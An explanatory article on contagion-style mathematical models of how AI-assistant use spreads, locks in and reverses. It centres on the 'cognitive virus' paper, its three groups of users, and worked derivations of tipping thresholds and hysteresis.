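# Tipping points and lock-in in the use of AI assistants: building the models, testing them and reversing reliance

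## Feedback, lock-in and tipping points: the ideas a reader needs

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks on request. People often start using them because colleagues, friends or teachers already do, and some later stop. Researchers describe how use spreads and declines with mathematical models, many of them adapted from the study of infectious disease. In the simplest models, use rises when a tool becomes easier to pick up and falls back by the same route when it becomes harder. In others, a small further change moves a population from little use to heavy use, and reversing that change does not bring the population back.

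The question came up for AI assistants because their use has spread quickly. In August 2026, 53% of respondents to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of American employees, used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Six months earlier, the same survey's figures were 50%, 28% and 13% (Kemp 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). In September 2026, *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, by Ricard Solé, Michael Levin and seven co-authors, argued that such use can spread like an infection and tip a population into lasting dependence.

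### A model with two groups

A model of adoption is a kind of bookkeeping. The modeller sorts a population into groups and then writes down how fast people move from one group to another. The smallest useful version has two groups, users and non-users, and three quantities:

- The adoption share, x, is the fraction of the population that regularly uses the technology. The remaining fraction, 1 − x, does not.
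- The transmission rate, β (beta), measures how fast existing users turn non-users into users, whether by direct example or through the norms and institutions they shape.
- The exit rate, δ (delta), is the rate at which users stop on their own, whatever anyone else does.

Users exert influence in proportion to their number, but influence only makes a difference when it lands on somebody who is not yet a user, and that happens a fraction 1 − x of the time. New users therefore arrive at the rate βx(1 − x). Users leave at the rate δx. Put together:

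growth of x = βx(1 − x) − δx

Epidemiologists call this the susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model because a person who recovers can catch the infection again. The comparison with disease is only mathematical and does not imply harm. *The dynamics of two-stage contagion* (Katriel, 2018) lists earlier contagion models of smoking, rumours, organized religion and the spread of ideas in a scientific community.

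The formula contains two feedbacks, meaning effects of the adoption share on its own growth. More users recruit more people, which speeds up growth, but they also leave fewer people to recruit, which slows it down.

Suppose β is 0.45 per month and δ is 0.10 per month, so one user in ten stops using the assistant each month. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real product. The table shows the two flows, in percentage points of the whole population per month, at several levels of adoption.

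| Adoption share | People starting | People stopping | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.10 | +0.35 |
| 20% | 7.2 | 2.0 | +5.2 |
| 50% | 11.25 | 5.0 | +6.25 |
| 78% | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 4.05 | 9.0 | −4.95 |

Growth starts slowly, speeds up and then fades, which produces the S-shaped curve familiar from studies of new products. At about 78% the flows cancel. A level of adoption that stays constant like this is an equilibrium, and school algebra is enough to find it. The flows balance when βx(1 − x) = δx. One solution is x = 0, since a population with no users has nobody to copy. For any other solution, divide both sides by x to get β(1 − x) = δ, and rearrange:

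x = 1 − δ/β

With the numbers above, 1 − 0.10/0.45 is 0.78.

If β is smaller than δ, the formula gives a negative share, which is impossible. Each user recruits at the rate β(1 − x), which never exceeds β, so people leave faster than they arrive at every level of adoption, and use dies out. Use also dies out when the two rates are equal, but more slowly.

We can also understand the threshold by counting how many new users each user brings in before quitting. A user who quits at a rate of 0.10 per month stays for ten months on average and, while users are still rare, brings in 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 others in that time. Epidemiologists call this count the basic reproduction number. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* that an infection in the SIS model disappears when the number is below 1 and spreads until it reaches a steady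 level when the number is above 1. At 78% adoption, only 22% of a user's contacts are still non-users, so each user brings in about 0.22 × 4.5 = 1 replacement and the share of users holds steady.

The model assumes that everyone is equally likely to influence everyone else and that all users quit at the same rate. The threshold at β = δ depends heavily on the first assumption. Krueger and colleagues note that in many kinds of large network the threshold vanishes, so any transmission rate above zero can keep an infection going. Offices and schools are networks, so the threshold may not exist in them.

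### Why the simple model has a threshold but no lock-in

Suppose δ stays at 0.10 while β rises slowly from a low value, giving adoption time to settle at each step. At β = 0.08, adoption dies out. It settles at 17% when β is 0.12, 50% at 0.20 and 78% at 0.45. If β is then lowered in the same way, adoption returns to 50% at 0.20 and 17% at 0.12, and falls toward zero below 0.10. Adoption settles at the same levels in both directions because the settled share, 1 − δ/β, depends only on the current rates, not on past use.

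Mathematicians call this kind of threshold, where a new equilibrium grows smoothly from zero, a transcritical bifurcation. *A generalized model of social and biological contagion* (2017) describes the standard SIS model as having a single such threshold. At or below it the infection dies out, and above it a stable share of the population stays infected. Use can likewise persist only above the threshold, and just above it the level of use is low.

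The return can still be slow. If β drops from 0.45 to 0.08 in the worked case, adoption takes about four years to fall from 78% to 10%, only because people quit slowly. An observer who checked after one year would find heavy use that the new conditions cannot sustain, and might wrongly conclude that the population was locked in. Distinguishing a slow decline from lock-in requires either a long record or a good estimate of the exit rate.

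### Two resting places: the marble in the tray

Adoption is like a marble in a tray whose floor has two hollows with a low ridge between them. The marble's left-to-right position represents the adoption share, and the tray's tilt represents outside conditions such as the transmission rate.

A marble at the bottom of a hollow is in a stable equilibrium, because it rolls back after a small nudge. A marble balanced on the ridge between two hollows is in an unstable equilibrium, because the slightest touch sends it down one side or the other. While the tray is level, the marble can rest in either hollow, and only its history determines which. Adoption is bistable in the same way when it has two different stable levels under the same conditions.

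If someone gradually tilts the tray to the right, the marble at first stays in the left hollow, which grows shallower. At some angle the hollow's right-hand wall flattens out and the marble rolls into the right hollow. Bringing the tray back to level does not return the marble, which rolls back only when someone tilts the tray to the left, past a different angle, and the right hollow flattens out. Physicists call this hysteresis, meaning that the state of a system depends on the path it took, so undoing a change does not undo its effect.

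For adoption, the angle at which the left hollow disappears corresponds to the upper threshold, the transmission rate above which low adoption cannot last. The angle at which the right hollow disappears corresponds to the lower threshold, the rate below which high adoption cannot last. Lock-in corresponds to the marble staying on the right after the tray is level again. The simple contagion model has no lock-in because its tray has only one hollow, which slides along as the tray tilts.

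A hard enough push can send a marble over the ridge without any tilting. Krueger and colleagues therefore distinguish tipping caused by slowly changing conditions from tipping caused by random shocks. They add a third kind, in which conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. All three fit the broad meaning of a tipping point as a point past which a small change in conditions or in adoption sets off a large, self-driven shift. Writers disagree about how much more the term should require. Some accept gradual change, while others insist on feedback, a threshold and persistence. Krueger and colleagues warn against assuming that abruptness, hysteresis and irreversibility always occur together. Water, for example, freezes abruptly but melts again when heated. Likewise, a sudden rise in AI use would not prove that the rise was hard to reverse.

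### What puts a second hollow in the tray

One way to get bistability is to make the first few users less persuasive. In the simple model, a single user is enough to convert a non-user. When people need repeated or multiple exposures instead, sociologists call it complex contagion. Plank, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *How complex behavioural contagion can prevent infectious diseases from becoming endemic*, modelled a protective behaviour that people take up only after contact with two others who practise it, so a lone practitioner recruits nobody. Each practitioner finds τx(1 − x) replacements on average, where τ (tau) is the speed of uptake relative to the speed of giving up.

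The product x(1 − x) is never larger than one quarter, so τ must exceed 4 before practitioners can replace themselves. If τ is 5, they can do so only when they make up between 28% and 72% of the population. A population that starts below 28% falls back to zero, and one that starts above 28% moves to 72% and stays there. In the landscape, 28% is the ridge and 72% is the bottom of the right-hand hollow. In this version, though, a population with no practitioners stays that way however large τ becomes, because a few scattered converts can never recruit.

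Katriel's model has both thresholds and so shows the whole loop. A person's first contact with an adopter usually only informs them, and a second contact makes them adopt. There is a small chance, 10% in the main example, that they adopt at first contact. Adopters never give up, but people leave the population and newcomers replace them, as in a school. The outcome depends on how many effective contacts an adopter makes before leaving. With five contacts, adoption that starts at 4% dies out, while adoption that starts at 5% grows to 56.5%.

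Katriel's formulas also show what happens when the number of contacts changes slowly. Starting from no adopters, adoption stays at zero until the number reaches 10, then jumps to 80%. If the number then falls, adoption declines gradually to about 22% at 3.6 contacts, then collapses to zero. Between 3.6 and 10 contacts, both zero adoption and sustained adoption are possible. Undoing the jump would therefore require cutting contacts to roughly a third of the level that caused it.

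Neither model is about AI, and neither proves that AI assistants spread this way. The main question is whether one early user in a workplace is enough to persuade others, or whether people wait until they see several colleagues using an assistant. A single adoption figure cannot answer this, because 32% could be the level where adoption settles in either kind of model, or adoption could still be changing.

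### Use, dependence and lock-in

Heavy use of AI, people's dependence on it and society's inability to go back can each occur without the others, though public discussion often treats them as one thing.

Wide use means that many people use AI, however little each of them uses it. Gallup's 53% includes employees who open an AI tool a few times a year, so its 32% figure for use at least a few times a week is closer to regular use. Even regular use can take up little time. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that it accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours. These figures come from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, a national survey series.

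Dependence is a condition of individuals. A person is persistently dependent when using an assistant has replaced a skill, so that they can no longer do the task as well on their own. An autonomous user may use the assistant just as often, but checks its output and can still do the task unaided. Surveys that ask how often people use an assistant, or whether their mental effort has changed, cannot distinguish the two. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that most frequent users reported no change in mental effort, but only a test without the tool would show how well they manage on their own.

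A population is locked in when high use persists after the conditions that produced it have been reversed. This does not require anyone to lose a skill or forget how to use the alternative. Holehouse and Pollitt (2022), in *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions*, studied people choosing between two technologies, where each person weighs the difference in cost against how many others use each one. A popular technology gets cheaper, improves with use and accumulates infrastructure, so under some conditions the population can settle on the worse option and stay with it. The economist W. Brian Arthur had earlier made this effect famous with a model of competing technologies. Holehouse and Pollitt also found that chance eventually frees a finite population from the worse choice, but this can take too long to matter in practice.

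Dependence can also occur without lock-in. In the simple contagion model, many users could lose a skill while they use the tool, and adoption would still fall along the same path it rose along once β fell, leaving former users who do the task badly. Dependence produces lock-in only if it feeds back into the rates, for example by making people slower to quit or by removing the colleagues who might have shown them how to work unaided. Wang's *Thresholds and traps in AI reliance* models such a feedback for people who turn to AI for advice and support. In the model, heavy reliance weakens their human relationships, which makes AI more attractive and dependence harder to leave. For some parameter values, low and heavy reliance are both stable, and a large enough shock to human relationships moves the population from one to the other.

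## Choosing the groups and the movements between them

A model with only users and non-users puts someone who checks everything an assistant writes in the same group as someone who can no longer write without it. *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* therefore divides users into two groups, making three groups in all. Most of its nine authors study complex systems, in which many small interactions add up to large collective changes. Solé works at the Complex Systems Lab of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, and his co-authors include David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University. The paper is theoretical, so they chose the groups and the movements between them, then calculated what would follow.

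### The three groups

Uncoupled people make little or no use of language models, the technology behind AI assistants. The other two groups are autonomous users, who still consult other sources, and persistently dependent users, who hand over mental work such as weighing evidence or composing an argument. Together they make up the adoption share, x. The paper's abstract calls autonomous users "coupled". The terms "coupled" and "uncoupled" come from physics, where two systems are coupled if the behaviour of one affects the other.

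Occasional users belong in the uncoupled group. *Científicos modelan los LLM como un “virus cognitivo”* (2026), a News Millenium report on the paper, puts people with only a weak link to language models in that group. *Wielkie modele językowe jako wirus poznawczy*, from the Polish science site KopalniaWiedzy.pl, also puts sporadic users there. If regular use means at least a few times a week, 68% of the employees in Gallup's August 2026 survey were uncoupled at work.

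### The four movements

People move between the groups in four ways, according to Primary's *Language models could trigger sudden shifts toward persistent cognitive dependence* (2026), a news article for which Solé answered questions.

| Movement | From | To | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-up | Uncoupled | Autonomous | Peers' habits, institutions' requirements, marketing |
| Abandonment | Autonomous | Uncoupled | Users drop the tool and return to independent habits |
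| Slide | Autonomous | Dependent | Handing over mental work becomes a habit |
| Return | Dependent | Autonomous | Training, professional duties to verify, designed friction |

A duty to verify might require a lawyer to look up every case that an assistant cites. Designed friction is software deliberately making the user do some of the thinking, for instance by asking for the user's own attempt before showing an answer.

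The calculation for three groups works the same way as for two. For example, a company of 1,000 people might have 400 who are uncoupled, 400 who are autonomous and 200 who are dependent, with a transmission rate β of 0.45 per month. Each month, 10% of autonomous users abandon the assistant and another 5% become dependent, while 2% of dependent users return to autonomy. All these numbers are illustrative.

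Users make up 60% of the company, so 0.45 × 0.6 × 400 = 108 people take up the assistant in the first month. Forty autonomous users abandon it, 20 become dependent, and 4 dependent users return to autonomous use. At the end of the month the company has 332 uncoupled people, 452 autonomous users and 216 dependent ones. A manager who counted only users would see a rise from 600 to 668 but would not know that the dependent group had grown by 16.

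The return rate is the lowest of the four in this example, and it determines how long dependence lasts. At 2% per month, a dependent user stays dependent for 50 months on average. A training programme that doubled the rate would cut this to 25 months, even if it had no effect on how many people use the assistant.

The table also leaves out any direct movement between the uncoupled and dependent groups, so dependent users have to pass through autonomous use on the way out. If a company bans its assistant overnight, its dependent users stop using it at once but don't recover their skills at once. They then behave like uncoupled people without having the same skills, so a modeller studying bans would need a fourth group for them.

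Using one rate for everybody in a group is also a simplification. It makes a person who started last week as likely to become dependent in a given month as someone who has used the assistant for three years. Habits usually take time to form, so a more realistic rate would rise with length of use. The fixed rate makes the model easier to solve but probably puts some people in the dependent group too early.

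### Support from people who think for themselves

With only these four movements, the model would add little to the simple contagion model. It can produce two stable outcomes because of a further assumption, called collective reinforcement, that independent reasoning is easier to keep up when other people are doing it too.

Solé explained the mechanism to Primary. Schools, workplaces and peers reward independent reasoning and give people practice in it. As more people hand their thinking to AI, there are fewer rewards and fewer chances to practice, and working things out alone begins to feel slow and unnecessary. More people then hand over their thinking, which reduces the rewards and practice further.

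While everyone on a report-writing team drafts unaided, the schedule might allow two days for a draft, colleagues comment on each other's reasoning, and new staff learn by asking. Once most drafts come from an assistant, the schedule might allow two hours. Independent work has then become harder, though nobody has forbidden it, because anyone who still drafts unaided misses deadlines and new staff have fewer people to learn from.

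In the model, this support gives users an additional reason to leave. Its strength is the reinforcement of independence, α (alpha), which adds to the exit rate δ. Suppose δ is 0.10 per month and α is 0.40. A lone user among people who all work without the tool leaves at a rate of 0.50 per month and so stays for two months on average. When everyone uses the tool, there are no independent colleagues to offer support, so the rate drops to 0.10 and the average stay is ten months, even though the product is the same. Between these extremes, the extra exit rate shrinks as independent people become rarer, and whether the model has a tipping point depends on how it shrinks.

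The estimated risk depends heavily on who counts as independent. Suppose two companies each have 80% of staff using an assistant regularly. In one, 70% are autonomous and 10% dependent, and in the other it is the reverse. If autonomous users also keep up the habit of careful reasoning, the first company has kept most of its support and the second has lost most of it. If only non-users provide support, the two companies are equally exposed. Counting autonomous users as independent fits Solé's explanation better, because Solé talks about independent reasoning, not about abstaining from AI. Counting only non-users is easier to calculate with, since a single number, x, describes the whole population, but it overstates the danger of adoption by people who check their work.

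KopalniaWiedzy.pl identifies this reinforcement as an important assumption of the model, and so far it is only an assumption. It is plausible for writing in schools, where teachers set the norms and a whole class follows. It is less obvious for skills that employers pay more for when they become scarce. If hardly anyone could check a contract unaided, the few who could might earn more, which would give others a reason to learn. Scarcity would then strengthen independence, and the feedback would run in the opposite direction.

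### Where dependence begins

In the definition Solé gave Primary, persistent dependence involves losing an ability the person used to have, and the loss shows when the tool is removed. Scaffolding is the opposite case, in which the tool supports or even strengthens the person's later performance without it.

Solé was cautious about applying the category to scientific work, programming, navigation, translation and accessibility. People in these fields have always worked through tools, and outside support may extend their autonomy. A programmer who can't write machine code hasn't lost a skill, because compilers took over that job long ago and few programmers ever learned it. A blind person may need a model to find out what a photograph shows, but the model did not take that ability away. Solé's test is whether AI has reduced a capacity that the person once had "and still has reason to retain".

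That last condition requires a value judgement. Many people could once do long division and no longer can, and most would say they have no reason to mind. It is harder to say whether an office worker has reason to keep the ability to write a summary unaided, and different employers, teachers and workers will disagree. Measurement cannot settle the question, so two researchers could give the same people the same test and disagree about how many are dependent.

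Solé's definition of persistent dependence also requires that the person *once had* the ability. This excludes a pupil who has used an assistant since their first essay and never learned to write one alone. The pupil does badly without the assistant, but has no earlier ability to lose. For a society worried about its future supply of independent thinkers, such pupils might matter as much as adults whose skills have faded. They would need a group of their own, or the definition would have to compare their ability with what they could have learned.

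The news accounts of the paper define the third group by behaviour. News Millenium describes users who persistently delegate mental operations to the model, and KopalniaWiedzy.pl describes people for whom AI is the main tool for finding information and doing tasks. Someone can fit either description and still have all their skills, at least for a while. For example, an experienced editor who began delegating all her editing last month is dependent by these descriptions but autonomous by Solé's.

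### How the paper treats competence

The paper also connects the three groups to cognitive competence, roughly how well people reason and work by themselves. It draws on an older distinction between two kinds of tool, which Залавская (2026) explains with examples in *Точка невозврата* ("Point of no return"), an article in the Russian magazine Computerra. Writing, a complementary artefact, extends memory and makes new kinds of reasoning possible, and learning to read reorganises circuits in the brain. A competitive artefact improves performance while it is in use but weakens the underlying skill, as a calculator can do to arithmetic and satellite navigation to spatial memory.

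Navigation thus appears both here and in Solé's list of fields where he would hesitate to speak of dependence. The two positions are compatible, since a driver's sense of direction can fade without the driver having any reason to regret it. On Solé's account, then, a weaker skill is not enough to make a person dependent.

In Залавская's account, a language model can be either scaffolding or a replacement. It is scaffolding when it suggests arguments that the user checks, disputes and reconstructs, and a replacement when it gathers, evaluates and writes the material and the user just accepts the result.

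*Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* warns in its abstract of abrupt losses in competence once a population passes a critical point. Suppose, using made-up scores, that uncoupled people and autonomous users average 100 on some unaided task and dependent users average 60. If a tipping point raises the dependent share of the population from 5% to 60%, the overall average falls from 98 to 76. The fall is sudden because the groups change size suddenly, but its direction and size depend on the score assumed for dependent users.

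According to News Millenium, the researchers present the drop in competence as an illustrative assumption, not a general finding about language models. They say later ability could hold steady or even rise where AI serves as scaffolding. If autonomous users scored 110 because they had learned from the exercise, a population with 30% uncoupled people, 60% autonomous users and 10% dependent ones would average 102, higher than if nobody used AI. KopalniaWiedzy.pl adds that the paper describes no experiment on lost skills and does not estimate how fast a real society would change.

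Solé's definition of dependence affects how much of this remains an assumption. If people count as dependent only after they have lost an ability, then dependent users have lower competence by definition, and only the size of the loss is unknown. If heavy delegation is enough to count as dependence, the direction of the change is also unknown, and researchers would have to measure it. The meaning of a curve of falling competence therefore depends on which definition the model uses.

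### When an employer or a software maker installs the tool

The simple contagion formula describes a habit people copy from each other, so it doesn't cover a company putting an assistant on every laptop at once, or a software maker adding one to a word processor people already have.

An outside push of this kind recruits people whether or not anyone around them uses the tool. Suppose it converts 2% of the remaining non-users each month. If nobody uses the assistant yet, the push adds 2 percentage points in the first month and imitation adds none. At 1% adoption, imitation with β = 0.45 adds about 0.45 points a month, still much less than the push. At 50% adoption, imitation adds 11.25 points and the push only 1. With these numbers, installation matters most at the start and imitation matters more later, which is one reason to keep both in the model.

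Primary describes a single "effective" transmission rate that combines peer habits, institutional mandates and platform marketing. This is reasonable if mandates become more common as use grows, for example because firms copy their competitors or because software makers add AI features in response to demand. Adoption then spreads among companies much as a habit spreads among people. But *Scientists Say LLMs Appear to Be Acting as a Cognitive Virus* (Tangermann, 2026), a report for the magazine Futurism, quotes the researchers as saying that the spread is contagion-like "because people learn from other people". That explanation covers imitation but not a one-time decision by a few executives at a software company.

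The distinction matters for anyone who wants to reverse the change, because a company can uninstall software in a day but no one can withdraw a norm that way. If installation caused most of the change, β would be a poor guide to what would happen when peer pressure eased.

Some AI tools may not fit the idea of take-up. *Invisible Architectures of Thought* (2025) describes AI as cognitive infrastructure, which runs all the time and shapes what people see before they are aware of it. A person picks up a calculator and puts it down, but software that ranks search results or summarises every incoming message has no moment at which the user starts or stops using it. Both β and δ therefore lose their plain meaning for such tools. The paper also warns that scaffolding can slide into substitution. Solé and his co-authors see the same danger but describe a different route to it.

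Lock-in can also be explained without contagion. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats it as a coordination problem, in which people choose whether to delegate work to AI and whether to verify the results, and each person's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that these choices can become self-sustaining norms that leave everyone worse off. In an office where nobody verifies, for example, a worker who started checking every answer would fall behind on output and get little credit for it. Each worker therefore has a reason to go on as before, even if all of them would prefer an office where everyone checked. A rule that applied to everybody could change this at once, whereas in a contagion model the habit of not checking would still have to decline person by person.

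### Dependence on AI for a single task

Most people do more than one kind of thinking in a week. An accountant who lets an assistant write all her emails but reconciles every account by hand doesn't belong wholly to any of the three groups.

Solé told Primary that the groups are "coarse-grained states, not clinical labels". Coarse-graining is standard in physics. A theory of gases, for example, uses temperature and pressure and ignores the path of each molecule. This works when the details left out don't affect the quantities the theory describes. Here that would mean the mix of tasks people depend on AI for doesn't affect how the population tips.

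Adding the detail back quickly makes the model unwieldy. With three possible states for each task, a person who does three tasks can be in 27 combinations, and one who does ten can be in 59,049. Running the model separately for each task, with its own groups and rates, works better. This suits Solé's definition, which concerns the loss of a particular capacity. It would also allow results to differ by skill, so translation might settle at heavy use with no worry about dependence while essay writing in schools stayed close to a tipping point.

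Separate models assume that the tasks don't affect each other, but sometimes they will. Someone who stops writing summaries may also read less closely. The accountant's colleagues, seeing how much time she saves on emails, may try the assistant on the accounts. In those cases, a modeller would have to add links between the tasks and estimate another rate for each link.

### Does the virus comparison add anything?

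Залавская traces the idea of contagious thought back to the novelist William Burroughs, who wrote about language as a virus in the 1970s. The biologist Richard Dawkins then coined the word "meme" for a unit of culture that passes from person to person, and later wrote of "viruses of the mind". The paper also compares language models with two more recent forerunners. Computer viruses spread by exploiting other people's machines and set off an arms race with antivirus software. Programming languages spread through institutions and communities and became the working basis of the digital economy. In this comparison, language models share features of both and also have an unprecedented capacity to take over mental work.

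An obvious objection to treating AI use as a contagion is that anything popular spreads from person to person. People buy refrigerators after seeing their neighbours', but comparing refrigerators to a virus teaches us little. The mathematics was also already in use for product adoption. Krueger and colleagues point out that Frank Bass's model of how new products spread is equivalent to the susceptible-infected model, the version of the contagion model in which nobody recovers. Sudden jumps in adoption can also happen without virus-like spread, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed with a model in which each person joins once enough others have. Suppose that in an office of 100 people, one will use an assistant unprompted, another needs to see one colleague using it, a third needs to see two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 use it.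 If the second person needs to see two colleagues instead of one, nobody follows the first and adoption stops at 1%.

Solé and his co-authors, quoted by Tangermann, define cognitive viruses as technologies that spread through culture because they are useful, and that can also increase dependence as people offload their thinking. Bass's buyers never change after they buy, but in the three-group model some users change, some recover, and the chance of recovery depends on what other people are doing. These claims could turn out to be false, which makes them more useful than the virus metaphor. They aren't unique to AI, though. Refrigerators also ended ice deliveries and most home preserving, and going back would be hard. The case for treating AI differently depends on the kind of skill it might replace.

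The researchers anticipated the complaint that "virus" implies harm. They say the analogy doesn't assume that people and language models have an inherently parasitic relationship, according to Diario de Cultura's *Científicos alertan que la IA puede actuar como un “virus cognitivo”* (2026). Biological viruses can cause disease, but they can also benefit their hosts or become partners in their evolution. Mammals, for instance, build the placenta with the help of genes from ancient viruses. The paper's "cognitive immunization" likewise means resisting uses of AI that replace abilities, not avoiding AI.

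The reply is fair to the paper, but the word "infection" still affects how people read it. Futurism ran Tangermann's article under a line saying that language models are "actively making us dumber", an effect that the researchers assumed in their model for illustration. Replacing "infection" with "take-up" and "recovery" with "exit" would not change any of the results.

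## Calculating when reliance takes off and when it can fall back

In the simple contagion model, adoption rises and falls along the same path. Adding the reinforcement of independence, α, can change that, and a short equation shows when. The equation is a minimal reconstruction that reproduces the behaviour reported for the model in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus*, but it is not the paper's published mathematics. It tracks only the adoption share, x, and the split between autonomous and dependent users comes in later.

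### Building the equation

New users arrive at the rate βx(1 − x), as before. Each user leaves at the rate δ, plus an extra amount that depends on how many people still work without the tool. Suppose it takes two such people together to draw a user away, for example a colleague who drafts unaided and a manager who allows time for it. If a fraction 1 − x of the population is independent, the chance that two people picked at random are both independent is (1 − x)². Each user then leaves at the rate δ + α(1 − x)², and the whole equation is:

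growth of x = x[β(1 − x) − δ − α(1 − x)²]

The first term in the square brackets is the number of people an average user recruits each month, and the other two together are the user's monthly chance of leaving. Adoption grows when the first term is larger than the other two combined.

Both rates fall as adoption rises, but at different speeds. When the independent share drops from 100% to 50%, recruitment halves, while the support for independence drops to a quarter. With δ = 0.10, α = 0.40 and β = 0.45 per month, a lone user stays two months on average, as in the earlier example, and recruits 0.9 people, too few to replace themselves. When half the population uses the assistant, each user leaves at a rate of 0.20 per month, stays five months and recruits about 1.1 people. So the habit cannot spread from one person, but it can keep growing once half the population has it.

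### Solving for the two thresholds

When almost nobody uses the assistant, 1 − x is practically 1 and the brackets reduce to β − δ − α. A small group of users shrinks if this is negative and grows if it is positive. The upper threshold, above which low adoption cannot last, is therefore:

β = δ + α

To find the other equilibria, set the brackets to zero, which gives β(1 − x) = δ + α(1 − x)². Dividing both sides by 1 − x leaves a formula for the transmission rate that would hold adoption steady at any chosen level:

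β = δ/(1 − x) + α(1 − x)

The first term rises with adoption because users have fewer people left to recruit, while the second falls because support for independence weakens. The table gives the required β for strong and weak reinforcement when δ is 0.10.

| Adoption share | β needed if α = 0.40 | β needed if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0% | 0.500 | 0.150 |
| 10% | 0.471 | 0.156 |
| 25% | 0.433 | 0.171 |
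| 50% | 0.400 | 0.225 |
| 75% | 0.500 | 0.413 |
| 90% | 1.040 | 1.005 |

Under weak reinforcement, the β needed to sustain adoption rises with the level of adoption, but under strong reinforcement it first falls and then rises. Equilibria are unstable where the required β falls. If adoption is at 25% with β at 0.433 and a few more people start using assistants, the required β drops below the actual β, so adoption keeps climbing. Where the required β rises, a few extra users push it above the actual β, and adoption slips back.

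The lower threshold is the smallest β in the column, since no level of adoption can hold steady below it. Some algebra finds it exactly. The right-hand side of the formula can be rewritten as:

[√(δ/(1 − x)) − √(α(1 − x))]² + 2√(αδ)

A square is never negative, so β can never be less than the second part. The lower threshold, below which high adoption cannot last, is therefore:

β = 2√(αδ)

At that point the square is zero, so (1 − x)² = δ/α and x = 1 − √(δ/α). This share is positive only if α > δ. Otherwise the required β only rises as x grows, and the model has one threshold and no lock-in. Two stable outcomes therefore require both strong enough reinforcement (α > δ) and a transmission rate between the two thresholds, which are (√α − √δ)² apart.

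These results agree with the published ones. Primary reports that the paper's model can have two stable outcomes when social reinforcement of autonomy exceeds the natural rate at which people abandon the technology. It also reports that the paper derives two thresholds, one of them transcritical. The reconstruction's upper threshold is also transcritical, though the equilibrium that branches off there is unstable when α exceeds δ. According to KopalniaWiedzy.pl, a gradual rise in pressure to use AI can cause a sudden shift in the paper's model that may persist after the pressure is removed. The reconstruction does the same, but a different equation could also meet all these conditions.

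### A jump from near zero to 75%

With δ = 0.10 and α = 0.40, the upper threshold is 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 and the lower one is 2√0.04 = 0.40. At β = 0.45, between the two, the equilibrium condition becomes a quadratic equation:

0.40(1 − x)² − 0.45(1 − x) + 0.10 = 0

The quadratic formula gives 1 − x = 0.82 or 0.305, so x is about 18% or 70%. Use is stable at zero and at 70%, and 18% is the tipping point between them. In a company of 1,000 people, the number of users would fall to zero if it started at 150, but grow to about 695 if it started at 210.

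The next table shows where adoption settles if a few people are always trying the assistant and β rises slowly from a low value, then falls again.

| β | α = 0.40, β rising | α = 0.40, β falling | α = 0.05, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |
| 0.30 | near 0% | near 0% | 65% |
| 0.39 | near 0% | near 0% | 73% |
| 0.41 | near 0% | 60% | 75% |
| 0.45 | near 0% | 70% | 77% |
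| 0.49 | near 0% | 74% | 79% |
| 0.51 | 76% | 76% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 81% | 81% | 83% |

With strong reinforcement, adoption stays near zero until β passes 0.50, then jumps to 75%. Bringing β back to 0.49 barely lowers it. Adoption slides to 50% as β falls to 0.40, and below that it collapses. With weak reinforcement, adoption starts to climb at a β of 0.15, and it rises and falls smoothly as β changes. Raising β from 0.49 to 0.51 adds about 76 points to adoption under strong reinforcement and one point under weak reinforcement.

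A small increase in β can trigger the jump, but adoption can still take years to rise. At β = 0.51, adoption takes about ten years to climb from 1% to 10%, because recruitment only just outpaces exit, and then less than three more years to reach 50%. For most of the first decade, an observer would see a small, slowly growing minority of users, although the conditions that carry adoption to 76% would already be in place. These durations depend on the made-up monthly rates.

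### Why stronger support delays the jump and makes it larger

At the upper threshold, β = δ + α, the equilibrium formula has two solutions for adoption, zero and 1 − δ/α, and the jump ends at the second. Comparing values of α, with δ still at 0.10, shows how reinforcement affects the timing and size of the change.

| α | Adoption takes off above β = | It jumps to | It collapses below β = | From |
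|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15 | no jump | 0.15 | no collapse |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 50% | 0.28 | 29% |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.40 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 89% | 0.60 | 67% |

Increasing reinforcement raises the upper threshold by an equal amount, so a population that strongly supports independent work can keep adoption low even when the transmission rate is high. At β = 0.49, adoption would be 79% in a population with α = 0.05 and almost zero in one with α = 0.40.

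But that protection weakens as adoption rises, with the extra exit rate falling from 0.40 per month near zero adoption to 0.025 at 75%. By the time adoption takes off, β is five times δ, and once the support has gone, little besides δ limits use. The reinforcement that delayed the takeoff therefore also makes it larger.

Low use in a school with strong norms could mean that transmission is weak, or that it is strong and the norms are still holding. Adoption figures look the same in both cases, but the school is close to a jump only in the second.

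The lower threshold also rises with α, but only in proportion to the square root of α. Quadrupling α from 0.20 to 0.80 doubles the lower threshold from 0.28 to 0.57 and triples the upper one from 0.30 to 0.90. Stronger support therefore widens the range of conditions in which the outcome depends on history.

### What the jump does to average competence

Splitting the users into autonomous and dependent groups requires two more rates. As in the earlier company example, suppose 5% of autonomous users become dependent each month and 2% of dependent users become autonomous again. Only autonomous users can give up the assistant, at the rate δ + α(1 − x)². The dependent group stops changing in size when 5% of the autonomous users equals 2% of the dependent users, which happens when five in seven users, or 71%, are dependent.

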